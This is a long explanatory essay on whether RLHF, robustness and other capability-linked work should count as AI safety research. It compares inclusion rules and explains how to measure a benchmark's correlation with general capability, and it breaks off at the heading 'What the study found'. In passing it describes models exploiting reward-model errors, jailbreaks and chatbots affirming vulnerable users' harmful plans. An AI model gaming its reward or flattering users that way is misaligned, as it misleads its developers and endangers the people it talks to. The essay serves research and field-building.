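# Whether to Count RLHF, Robustness and Other Capability-Linked Work as AI Safety Research

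## Why some AI research is both safety work and capability work

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues something its designers did not intend. Much of this research also makes the systems better at ordinary tasks. A chatbot that invents fewer facts does less damage and is also a better product. A car's vision system that still recognises a stop sign under snow will cause fewer crashes and score higher on an ordinary accuracy test. Anyone who surveys the field or counts the people in it has to decide whether to include such work.

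A good example is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which the AI company Anthropic released in April 2022. The researchers took language models, which produce text by predicting the next word, and trained them further on human preferences. Crowdworkers chatted with the models and saw two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for help with everyday text tasks and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, so that training could steer the models away from such replies.

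Models trained on both sets of judgements were very helpful and much less harmful. On ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, small models got worse, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) did better than before on questions without worked examples and about as well as before on questions with them. Models that had already specialised in code became better at programming.

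There is a case for calling the paper by Bai and colleagues safety research, since the training it describes made harmful replies rarer and that was one of its aims. But a company with no interest in safety would have had good commercial reasons to run the same training. Bai and colleagues see this overlap as good news, because a developer who loses nothing by making a model less harmful has little reason to skip the step. A sceptic could reply that if the training is profitable, companies would have done it without a safety field.

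### Benchmarks, capability and the disputed topics

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, one of the tests in the Anthropic paper, consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of school and professional subjects. A safety benchmark has the same form but measures a property such as honesty or resistance to attack. TruthfulQA, for example, contains questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception.

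General capability means what a model can do across many tasks, and researchers usually estimate it from scores on several knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) relates the term to accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) Research is capability-correlated when the safety metric it targets tends to rise as models become more capable, even without any safety effort. Preference training is the best-known case, and three other topics raise the same difficulty.

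Instruction-following is a model's ability to do what the user asked, including keeping to constraints such as a word limit. A raw language model has no particular tendency to do this, because its training rewards only plausible continuations of text.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs change. Inputs may naturally differ from the training data, which researchers call distribution shift, or an adversary may craft them to make the system fail.

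Factuality, the tendency to state true things and not make things up, mixes several properties. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (it should rain on 70% of the days for which a model gives a 70% chance of rain) and honesty (asserting only what the model holds to be true).

### How RLHF works

Preference fine-tuning means training a model further on judgements of which outputs are better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Bai and colleagues regard only three steps as essential: collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and running reinforcement learning against it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows the scale of each step for InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3.

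People compare two or more outputs for the same prompt and mark which they prefer. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this and gathered rankings on about 33,000 prompts. It had first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors wrote, a step Anthropic left out. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data are a fairly noisy record of one particular group's preferences.

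**Reward model.** A second network learns to predict those choices. It gives each output a number, r, and the difference between two numbers determines how likely a person is to prefer one output to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A about a 73% chance of winning, and equal scores give each a 50% chance. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Chess ratings use the same idea, in that the gap between two players' ratings determines the predicted odds of a win.

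**Reinforcement learning.** The language model now writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method is affordable because no person has to read each answer. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

The reward model only approximates what people want, and a model trained against it can exploit its errors. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained the language model against one and scored it with both. The scores agreed well up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that some of the apparent improvement was not real.

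InstructGPT's results show that the same training can improve both capability and safety. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, they produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. But when told to be as biased as possible, they produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size, because they followed instructions better. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that follows its users' intentions more closely is also easier to misuse.

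### How these topics came under the safety label

The overlap dates from the first widely read research agendas. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out five problems related to accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. One was "scalable oversight", or how to train a system when people can check only a small share of what it does. Their proposed remedies included a model that learns to predict the reward, which is the core of RLHF. They added that progress on scalable oversight would probably help reinforcement learning "independent of its relevance to safety".

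Another of the five was robustness to distribution shift. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and often remains confident in its mistakes. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems that perform well on unfamiliar inputs and can detect when they are failing. They remarked that a speech system that was well calibrated on noisy and accented speech would obviously have practical value. So they knew when they put these topics on the safety list that the work had other uses.

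A year later two of them, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, tested the learned reward with other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. With about 900 comparisons, gathered in less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task that had no ready-made reward formula. When they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, agents sometimes behaved oddly. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

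Christiano and colleagues gave both a safety reason and a capability reason for the same experiments, in which they trained agents using human preferences. If people could communicate their real objectives to a machine, that would ease the worry about systems whose objectives differ from human values. It would also extend reinforcement learning to the many tasks that lack a well-specified reward.

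By 2021 the label had widened. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, defined machine-learning safety as "ML research aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare but extreme events. They divided it into four areas:

- Robustness, which covers both unusual events and deliberate attacks.
- Monitoring, which includes detecting anomalies and making a model's outputs honest and truthful.
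- Alignment, which includes learning human values that are hard to specify.
- Systemic safety, or the use of machine learning against wider hazards such as cyberattacks.

Two of the four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 paper. The survey *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the 2021 paper's scope as wider because it includes monitoring and systemic effects.

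Taken alone, that definition would admit almost any useful research. Hendrycks and colleagues narrowed it by concentrating on problems that greater capability should make worse, or that looked likely to become harder during the decade. Their examples of values to learn were wellbeing and fairness, which are quite different from a customer's preference for one summary over another. In December 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) brought usefulness into the definition of alignment more directly. It described an assistant aligned with human values as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless", so making a model more helpful counts as alignment work under that description.

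### Capabilities externalities and safetywashing

In June 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika described two ways to improve model A's score on a safety measure. Model B has a better safety score and the same general capability as A, while model C has improved on both. Hendrycks and Mazeika call C's extra capability a capabilities externality, a side effect of pursuing the safety measure. They do not regard it as bad in itself. A more intelligent model may avoid blunders, but it may also do more damage if misused, so C's net effect on safety is hard to know and B is the clearer improvement.

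Safety work and capability work can each advance the other. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of general data, makes models more accurate and improves several measures of robustness. As a case of safety work that improves capabilities, Hendrycks and Mazeika single out preference training on tasks such as summarising and writing code. Developers often say such training captures human values, but users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns to please them will tend to become smarter. Truthfulness has a similar problem, since one way to make a model more truthful is to make it more accurate.

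Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for differential safety progress, which is improvement in a safety property beyond what the accompanying rise in capability would have produced. They cite a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the idea of differential progress. Suppose that models of one generation typically score 60 on a safety test, and that the next, more capable generation would score 70 with no special effort. A new method that brings the next generation to 78 has contributed 8 points. Reporting the full 18-point gain would be accurate but would overstate the method's contribution. In their example from image recognition, standard models with higher ordinary accuracy are also better at flagging anomalous images, but some methods improve the flagging while leaving accuracy about the same. Safety can therefore be improved separately from capability, at least for some problems.

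The term "safetywashing", for failing to separate them, spread a few weeks later. Scholl (2022) proposed it in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, by analogy with greenwashing, the practice of making a company or product look kinder to the environment than it is. Scholl's AI example was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the safest path to general intelligence. The term may not have been new, since one reader replied that it had been common in AI ethics circles in 2018.

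Safetywashing now means presenting a capability gain as a safety gain, whether deliberately or not. Scholl suspected that some of the hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels, a stock example of greenwashing, come from people who earnestly care. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in a similar sense and reports that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability. The analogy with greenwashing is imperfect because outsiders can measure a factory's emissions, but researchers disagree about what makes an AI system safe. The accusation can therefore become a way to dismiss a rival's approach.

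### What the boundary changes

What an overview counts as safety research affects how large the field looks. Companies routinely fine-tune models on human data, usually for their own use cases. Ouyang and colleagues distinguish their work from this practice by its purpose, since it was meant to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. By that test, two engineers could run nearly identical training code and only one would be doing alignment work. The choice of rule therefore determines whether a large group of people at AI companies is included in the count.

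Where the line is drawn also affects how fast the field seems to move. If an overview counts every benchmark whose scores rise as models get larger, safety will appear to advance even in a year when nobody worked on it. A strict overview may understate progress by leaving out the fall from 41% to 21% in invented information, which matters to anyone who relies on a summary, whatever else improved at the same time.

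Newcomers and funders use overviews of AI safety research to decide what to work on or fund. Ren and colleagues complain that a poorly defined field leaves researchers confused about how they can contribute. If an overview is too broad, a student may spend years, or a foundation its money, on work that companies would have funded anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that general capabilities research is hardly neglected. An overview that is too narrow can also misdirect people. Ouyang and colleagues argue that work on today's products shows researchers which alignment techniques succeed and which fail, and that several proposals for aligning systems more capable than humans build on RLHF. A funder who excluded RLHF would also be withholding support from work those proposals depend on.

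## Choosing a rule for what counts as safety research

An inclusion rule is the stated test that an overview's compilers use to decide whether a paper, person or organisation counts as part of safety research. Compilers have to write their own because nobody has the authority to set one for everyone. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks AI research in an online almanac, points out that AI safety has no authoritative journal and no single category in the leading paper repositories. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre whose analysts helped ETO with its definition, calls "AI safety" a "fuzzy catch-all".

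Existing overviews mostly go by the topic of the work, by its purpose, or by the organisation that employs the researchers. Ren and colleagues propose going by effect, which means asking whether the work improves safety separately from capability. Four invented papers make the differences easier to see:

- The preference-loss paper introduces a new loss function (the quantity that training tries to make small) for preference fine-tuning. People prefer the new chatbot's answers to the old one's 58% of the time, which is its win rate.
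- The instruction-data paper describes a set of training examples whose instructions run to several pages. Models trained on it meet more of the requirements in a long brief.
- The retrieval paper presents a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers and makes a third fewer factual errors.
- The adversarial-training paper describes training a model on prompts designed to extract help with crimes. Afterwards the model complies with far fewer harmful requests, and its accuracy on ordinary tests is the same as before.

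Suppose also that the authors do not explain why they did the work, and that nobody knows who employs them.

### By topic

ETO counts research as safety research if it focuses on making AI systems perform their intended functions in the real world "with minimal adverse side effects". ETO reasons that good laboratory results may not carry over, because the data or the requirements can change after release and some users will supply malicious inputs. If the developers have not stated what a system is for, ETO assumes they do not want it to do anything a reasonable outsider would condemn, such as, in the case of a car, killing people.

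ETO illustrates this general definition with two lists of examples. Topics that ordinarily count include robustness, reward specification, explainability, unwanted bias, and alignment with human values and intentions. General gains in accuracy or efficiency do not count, although ETO grants that accuracy has some relevance to robustness. Safety must also be the main subject, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article is not enough. An article is less likely to count if its authors stress benchmark gains as key evidence of its value.

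The adversarial-training paper clearly counts, because ETO lists research on adversarial inputs. The preference-loss paper is harder to classify because it deals with alignment to human intentions, but its main evidence is a win rate. The case for the instruction-data paper is slightly stronger. ETO normally excludes work on producing data, but makes an exception for data that directly affects how a deployed system performs, as these examples would. Neither list mentions factuality. The retrieval paper could count if an invented fact is considered an adverse side effect, but it is probably more natural to treat the paper as a general gain in accuracy.

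A topic rule can be applied without knowing anyone's motives, so it is practical for very large collections of articles. ETO could train a classifier on labels from CSET staff and run it over a whole corpus. A topic rule is probably the only workable choice for tracking trends across years or countries.

One problem is that a single topic can cover very different work. Robustness research includes both a method that helps a factory camera read dusty labels and a defence against people seeking instructions for a weapon. ETO describes its definition as "broad by design" and warns that users with a more specific idea of safety may be looking at the wrong body of research. The rule can also be too strict. It ordinarily leaves out research agendas, so a literal reading would exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which did much to establish robustness and learned rewards as safety topics.

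Other topic lists would classify some papers differently. CSET's own earlier brief covers robustness, interpretability (research into how models work internally) and reward learning, in which a model learns both what its objective should be and how to meet it. RLHF fits that last description, so the preference-loss paper would have a stronger case for inclusion under the brief than under ETO's definition.

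*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also limits the kind of system, covering general-purpose AI but not narrow systems such as self-driving cars. A study of stop signs under snow could therefore count for ETO but fall outside the Singapore list. Casper and Mindermann describe their subject as research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and the word "merely" leaves room for work that does both. For instance, they say that progress on the reliability and security of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) helps innovation as much as it protects people.

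Compilers often borrow a taxonomy instead of choosing a rule, and two recent taxonomies put RLHF under safety. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a long survey, defines alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, with more attention to their objectives than to their capabilities. It places RLHF under "learning from feedback" and gives it the main objectives of keeping systems under human control and keeping them ethical. Adversarial training appears in a different branch, with robustness as its main objective. A rougher 2025 taxonomy by a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, puts RLHF under value learning, next to training on written principles.

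These schemes are useful for arranging a chapter but poor for deciding what belongs in it, because a taxonomy only shows where a paper goes once somebody has decided to include it. The preference-loss paper would be placed beside RLHF without anyone asking whether the new loss made a model safer.

### By purpose

The 2025 shallow review of technical AI safety, a yearly survey of research agendas, covers technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world, including work on instruction-following. Its *Methodology* page describes the scope as "technical AGI safety". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The reviewers leave out misuse, policy and general capability evaluations, among other things.

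The reviewers couldn't search a database for researchers' intentions, so they gathered papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, added everything by about 120 safety researchers, and then went through a filtered list by hand. In practice, this kind of purpose rule depends partly on a paper's wording and partly on its authors' reputations.

Preference fine-tuning raises a further difficulty for a test of intention. The review has a heading for "iterative alignment", which means improving a model's outputs round after round, and the *Methodology* page calls this agenda "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". People who are not consciously pursuing a safety agenda can hardly pass such a test. The reviewers seem to be judging the work by what it is good for, regardless of what the researchers intended.

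None of the four invented papers clearly passes or fails, because none states its aims. The instruction-data paper has the best claim, because the review names its topic, and the preference-loss paper would fit under iterative alignment. The retrieval paper probably doesn't count, because it deals with wrong answers from today's chatbots rather than large effects of future systems. The adversarial-training paper would be included under every topic list, but it is somewhat doubtful here because helping criminals is misuse, which the review excludes, although it does include defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals).

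A rule chosen for a different purpose can count much more work as safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The harms need not be catastrophic or in the future. They count RLHF and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The retrieval paper would also qualify if its authors wanted to protect people from false information.

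Harding and Kirk-Giannini reach this definition by asking what a concept of AI safety should be for. They want one that explains what the standard examples have in common and helps reduce harm. The second requirement matters because a field's boundary influences what researchers read, who works with whom, and which experts policymakers listen to. If a narrow concept keeps useful people out of those conversations, that is a practical reason to change it.

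They anticipate the complaint that their rule admits everything, and reply that it excludes much ethical work on AI, including research on legitimate power, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on using AI to help people flourish. This is a fair answer, but it does little to reassure someone worried about capability research, because none of the excluded examples is a paper on making models more capable. Their point that a project can belong to several fields at once is more helpful, since it means a paper on RLHF could count as both safety research and capability research.

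Under any purpose rule, researchers can get their work counted as safety research by simply saying that safety is its purpose. Ren and colleagues suspect that some researchers present capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. The rule can just as easily miss work that improves safety, since an engineer who fixes a dangerous fault may never use the word "safety". A purpose rule still suits a guide for newcomers, who mostly want to know which problems people are trying to solve and whom they could join.

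### By organisation

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists organisations that work on AI safety and estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each, where several part-time workers can add up to one FTE. When a reader asked for the criterion, McAleese answered that the technical list covers teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. To estimate the FTEs, McAleese used staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made an intuitive guess.

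This rule classifies people, so applying it to a paper requires finding out who wrote it. If a listed university group devised the new preference loss, its members are already in the count, but a product team at an AI company that devised the same loss would probably be left out. McAleese counts only 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, which cannot include everyone there who trains models on human preferences. The reader who asked for the criterion was surprised by how small the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were, and McAleese conceded that the method could miss many employees who work on safety some of the time.

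An organisation rule can also count too much. Ren and colleagues complain that people tend to accept work from safety teams and famous safety researchers as safety research by default, even when it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from an ordinary capability paper. They call the label "often sociological rather than scientific". That may be tolerable for a head count, since people have employers and job titles, which make the rule relatively easy to apply and let another compiler check it. It would be a mistake to use the rule to decide which papers improve safety.

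### By effect

Ren and colleagues would define AI safety as a set of research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". Under this definition, work that correlates with capabilities does not count as safety research, and the researchers' motives and employer don't matter.

The preference-loss paper fails this test because Ren and colleagues found that standard measures of human preference largely rise with general capability. They treat instruction-following as part of the same area, so the instruction-data paper probably fails too, though a benchmark of very long instructions might behave differently and would need to be checked. The adversarial-training paper passes because resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability among the models Ren and colleagues tested, and ordinary accuracy did not change in the invented case.

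The retrieval paper is hard to classify. Ren and colleagues regard most truthfulness benchmarks as measures of accuracy, which would exclude the paper. But adding a lookup system to an existing model could reduce its errors without changing its reasoning scores, and that resembles the differential progress that Hendrycks and Mazeika asked for. Ren and colleagues know of this defence, which amounts to holding the model constant while testing a safety method, but they distrust it because such norms have been weak. Once a measure becomes popular, developers can raise their scores by building a more capable model, and later papers stop controlling for the difference. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer measures with the control built in.

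An effect rule is the right kind of rule for choosing benchmarks or judging whether a reported safety gain is more than a capability gain, but it is awkward as the boundary of a whole field. It can't classify work that has no accepted measure. Ren and colleagues themselves left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model) because these areas lacked established benchmarks. Theoretical work would also go unclassified.

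The verdicts also go out of date. Ren and colleagues think that some older tests built from difficult or altered examples may have measured something distinct from overall performance in earlier models, but that scores on them now largely follow it. A paper could then count as safety research when it appears and lose that status a few years later. They accept that safety properties change over time, which seems reasonable for deciding what to work on next but would frustrate a historian of the field.

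### The verdicts side by side

The table applies ETO's definition for topic, the shallow review's for purpose, McAleese's for organisation and Ren and colleagues' for effect. "Open" means that the rule does not settle the case on the facts given.

| Invented paper | Topic | Purpose | Organisation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference loss raises chat win rate | Open: alignment is listed, but the evidence is a benchmark gain | Open, leaning in | Open: depends on the team | Out |
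| Data improves following of long instructions | Open, leaning in | Open, leaning in | Open: depends on the team | Open, leaning out |
| Retrieval cuts factual errors | Open, leaning out | Open, leaning out | Open: depends on the team | Open, leaning out |
| Adversarial training lowers harmful compliance at the same accuracy | In | Open: may count as misuse | Open: depends on the team | In |

Only three of the sixteen verdicts are firm, so a one-sentence definition leaves most of the hard decisions to whoever sorts the papers. Two careful people could apply the same definition and produce quite different lists. Compilers would tell readers more by publishing their decisions on a few borderline papers than by refining the definition.

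### The case for a broad boundary

Systems that are unreliable in ordinary ways are already harming people. Casper and Mindermann report incidents, including suicides, in which chatbots sometimes affirmed vulnerable people's harmful beliefs and plans. Work that makes a model less prone to agreeing with its user may also make it a better product, but given these harms, it would be odd not to count that work as safety research.

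In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) support a broad definition of safety research by comparing AI with older technologies. Safety research in aviation and nuclear power has always dealt with reliability, and they see AI safety as a continuation of that work. They reviewed mainly peer-reviewed papers, excluding any that were not primarily about AI, did not include a clear need for safe AI in their stated motivation, or were too specific to one application to offer general lessons. The largest group of remaining papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in training data or corrupted inputs. They classified a paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback under "lack of control enforcement", one of their types of safety risk.

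Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that outsiders will identify AI safety with existential risk alone. That picture may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the work involves, and harden opposition to safety measures among people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would keep existential risk as part of the field but do not want it to define the field.

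The review is weaker evidence about what the literature contains than it first appears. The database search looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it was bound to return a lot of robustness research. Screening for motivation removed some of it, but noise and outliers are still prominent partly because of the search terms. The argument from present harm does not depend on the search and is the better reason for a broad boundary.

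### The case for a narrow boundary

The case for a narrow rule is that if developers would do the work anyway because it sells, calling it safety research adds nothing and makes the field look better staffed than it is. In a 2020 essay on research areas and their relevance to existential safety, Critch applied this reasoning to robustness and preference learning. Critch argued that companies have every incentive to pay for robustness because they cannot sell products that break when conditions change. Preference learning has long been crucial to advertising, and Critch expected its main use to be modelling consumers well enough to make things they want to use or click on.

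Critch scored ten research areas for helpfulness to existential safety, giving preference learning and robustness 1 out of 10 each and interpretability 8. Preference learning's score for neglect fell from 5 out of 10 in 2015 to 1 in 2020, with a forecast of 0 for 2030. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective. Besides neglect, part of Critch's reasoning was that progress in alignment could do harm by bringing powerful systems into use sooner, leaving society less time to agree on treaties.

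However, Critch did not propose removing robustness from AI safety. The essay uses "AI safety" in its everyday sense, which includes self-driving cars, and "existential safety" for preventing outcomes as bad as human extinction or worse. Using a separate term for the narrower field seems better than fighting over the broad one. Someone compiling a list of research only on extinction risk can say so in its title.

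The claim that developers would do the work anyway is also weaker than it sounds, because commercial incentives can produce some safety without producing enough. Casper and Mindermann note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and they call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt them. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a 2026 blog post that offers its author's intuitions, similarly argues that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept pace with the higher stakes. And preventing plane crashes is considered safety engineering even though aircraft makers lose business when their planes crash.

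So the narrow argument is strong advice about where to put the next grant but a weak definition of safety research, because whether a topic is neglected depends on who is funding it this year. Critch's own scores show how quickly that can change. An overview for regulators or the public should draw the boundary broadly, since those readers need to know about any work that reduces harm. An overview for funders or students choosing a career can begin with the same list and note whether a developer would probably pay for each entry without outside help. The preference-loss paper would then stay on the list, though a foundation with a small budget could skip it.

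## Measuring whether a safety benchmark tracks general capability

Sorting research by its effect requires a way to tell whether a safety score rises with general capability. Ren and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2024 and tried it on dozens of language models. They knew of no earlier study that had compared safety benchmarks with capability this way. Anyone with a table of test results can repeat the comparison.

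The capabilities correlation measures how closely a ranking of models by a safety benchmark agrees with a ranking of the same models by general capability. The capability score combines each model's results on ordinary knowledge and reasoning tests. If the correlation is high, a developer could probably climb the safety ranking just by building a more capable model.

### Combining the capability tests

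The measurement starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used twelve benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K (school maths problems), MedQA (a medical exam) and several tests of common sense.

The columns are not comparable as they stand. A gap of ten points is large on a test where every model scores between 50 and 65, and small on one where scores run from 5 to 90. The remedy is to standardise each column, using its standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out the scores are:

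z = (score − column mean) / column standard deviation

Every column then has a mean of 0 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1. A model with a z of 1 on some test scored one standard deviation above the sample mean.

The next step is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to summarise many related measurements with a few numbers. With two tests, each model is a point on a graph, with its result on one test on the horizontal axis and its result on the other on the vertical axis. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the other, so the points form a cloud that stretches from bottom left to top right. The first principal component is the line through the cloud along which the points are most spread out, and a model's capability score is its position along that line. The calculation is the same for twelve tests, although the graph can't be drawn.

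In symbols, the score is a weighted sum of a model's standardised results on the b benchmarks:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_b z_b

PCA picks the weights that give this score the largest possible variance across the models, subject to the constraint that w₁² + w₂² + … + w_b² = 1. Without the constraint, making all the weights bigger would increase the variance.

A plain average would give each test the same weight, while PCA gives more weight to the tests that best separate the models, as one of the researchers explains in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, their post about the study. The same researcher suspects that a plain average would produce very similar results. The weights do tend to be close together. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a PCA of newer benchmarks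 in which all the weights are positive and the twelve largest range from 0.19 to 0.30.

Suppose five invented models take a knowledge test and a maths test:

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Knowledge (z) | Maths (z) | Capability score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.41 | −0.92 | −1.65 | 1 |
| B | 50 | 20 | −0.71 | −0.46 | −0.83 | 2 |
| C | 60 | 15 | 0.00 | −0.69 | −0.49 | 3 |
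| D | 70 | 35 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 4 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 1.41 | 1.85 | 2.30 | 5 |

With two positively correlated tests, both weights are always about 0.707, so E's score is 0.707 × (1.41 + 1.85), or 2.30. Model B is better than C at maths, but C's lead in knowledge is larger once both columns are on the same scale, so C ranks higher overall. The first component accounts for 94% of the variance in this table, so a single number per model loses very little information.

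PCA finds a line but doesn't determine which end is "more capable", so software sometimes returns every weight as negative. Anyone repeating the calculation should check for this and, if it happens, multiply all the weights by −1. Default settings also may not reproduce Ren and colleagues' scores exactly, because they computed rank correlations between the benchmarks as an intermediate step, whereas most software, given standardised columns, uses ordinary (Pearson) correlations.

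### Comparing the two rankings

The capabilities correlation is a Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. Rank the models from 1 for the lowest score to n for the highest, once by capability and once by safety. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and no two models tie, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Tied models each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy, and the analyst calculates the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks.

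The five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability. Suppose they rank 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5 on one safety test. Only B and C have changed places, so the squared differences in rank are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 2. With five models, n × (n² − 1) is 120, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 0.9. Ren and colleagues would write this as 90%.

On a second safety test, the ranks are 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3. The squared differences are 9, 0, 4, 9 and 4, which total 26, so the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. If anything, the more capable models did slightly worse on this test. Five models are far too few for a real study, since a correlation of −0.3 could easily arise by chance. Even a correlation of 0.9 or higher occurs in 5 of the 120 possible orders.

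Rank correlations suit benchmarks because scores rarely rise in a straight line and instead bunch together as models approach full marks. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, a page comparing benchmarks with one another, gives this reason for preferring them. But ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores, so a safety test on which the best and worst models differ by two points can still have a 100% correlation with general capability.

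Besides its correlation with capability, Ren and colleagues refer to a benchmark's slope, which is how much its score changes as the capability score rises. A benchmark with a high correlation and a steep slope is the easiest to use for safetywashing, because a more capable model will score much higher on it. If the slope is shallow, capability brings only small gains, so even a safety technique with a modest effect could stand out. A replication should therefore plot the scores as well as compute the correlation.

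### The models and the yardsticks

Ren and colleagues ran the analysis separately on 27 base models, which had only been pretrained, and 26 chat models, which had been further trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. All came from families with downloadable weights, such as Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Falcon, and ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters. The main analysis leaves out closed models such as GPT-4o, partly because some tests require the probability a model assigns to each possible answer, which was hard to obtain for these models.

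The first component explained 78.3% of the variance among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models, so one number per model captures most of the differences on twelve varied tests. The scores also look sensible. Llama-3 8B Instruct scored 1.10, almost the same as the older Llama-2 70B Chat at 1.21, although it has about a ninth as many parameters. These values are relative to the other models in the sample, so adding or removing a few models would change them.

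The models are now old, but a dominant first component still appears in recent data. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that it explained 79.4% of the variance across 96 configurations of frontier models on twelve benchmarks.

As a parallel check, Ren and colleagues correlated the safety scores with training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training each model. This avoids any dependence on the choice of capability tests. Where developers had not published the figure, the researchers estimated it with a common approximation:

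training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads) would take about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Ren and colleagues had or could estimate compute for 21 of the 26 chat models. Among base models, compute and the capability score had a rank correlation of 96.5%.

For comparison, the chat models' capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. A safety benchmark whose correlation with general capability is in that range tracks it about as closely as one capability benchmark tracks another. As a human comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing.

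They treat any correlation below 40% as low but set no exact threshold for high. They describe Chatbot Arena's 62.1% as high, although it is slightly below the average for capability tests. The 40% line is a judgement, but it is reasonable for a sample of this size. With 26 independent models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would exceed about 39% in either direction only one time in twenty.

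Someone repeating the study today should recalculate the average. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between capability benchmarks, and Zhu reports a mean of 0.79, so a correlation of 0.65 would now be somewhat weaker than usual for two capability benchmarks.

### What the study found

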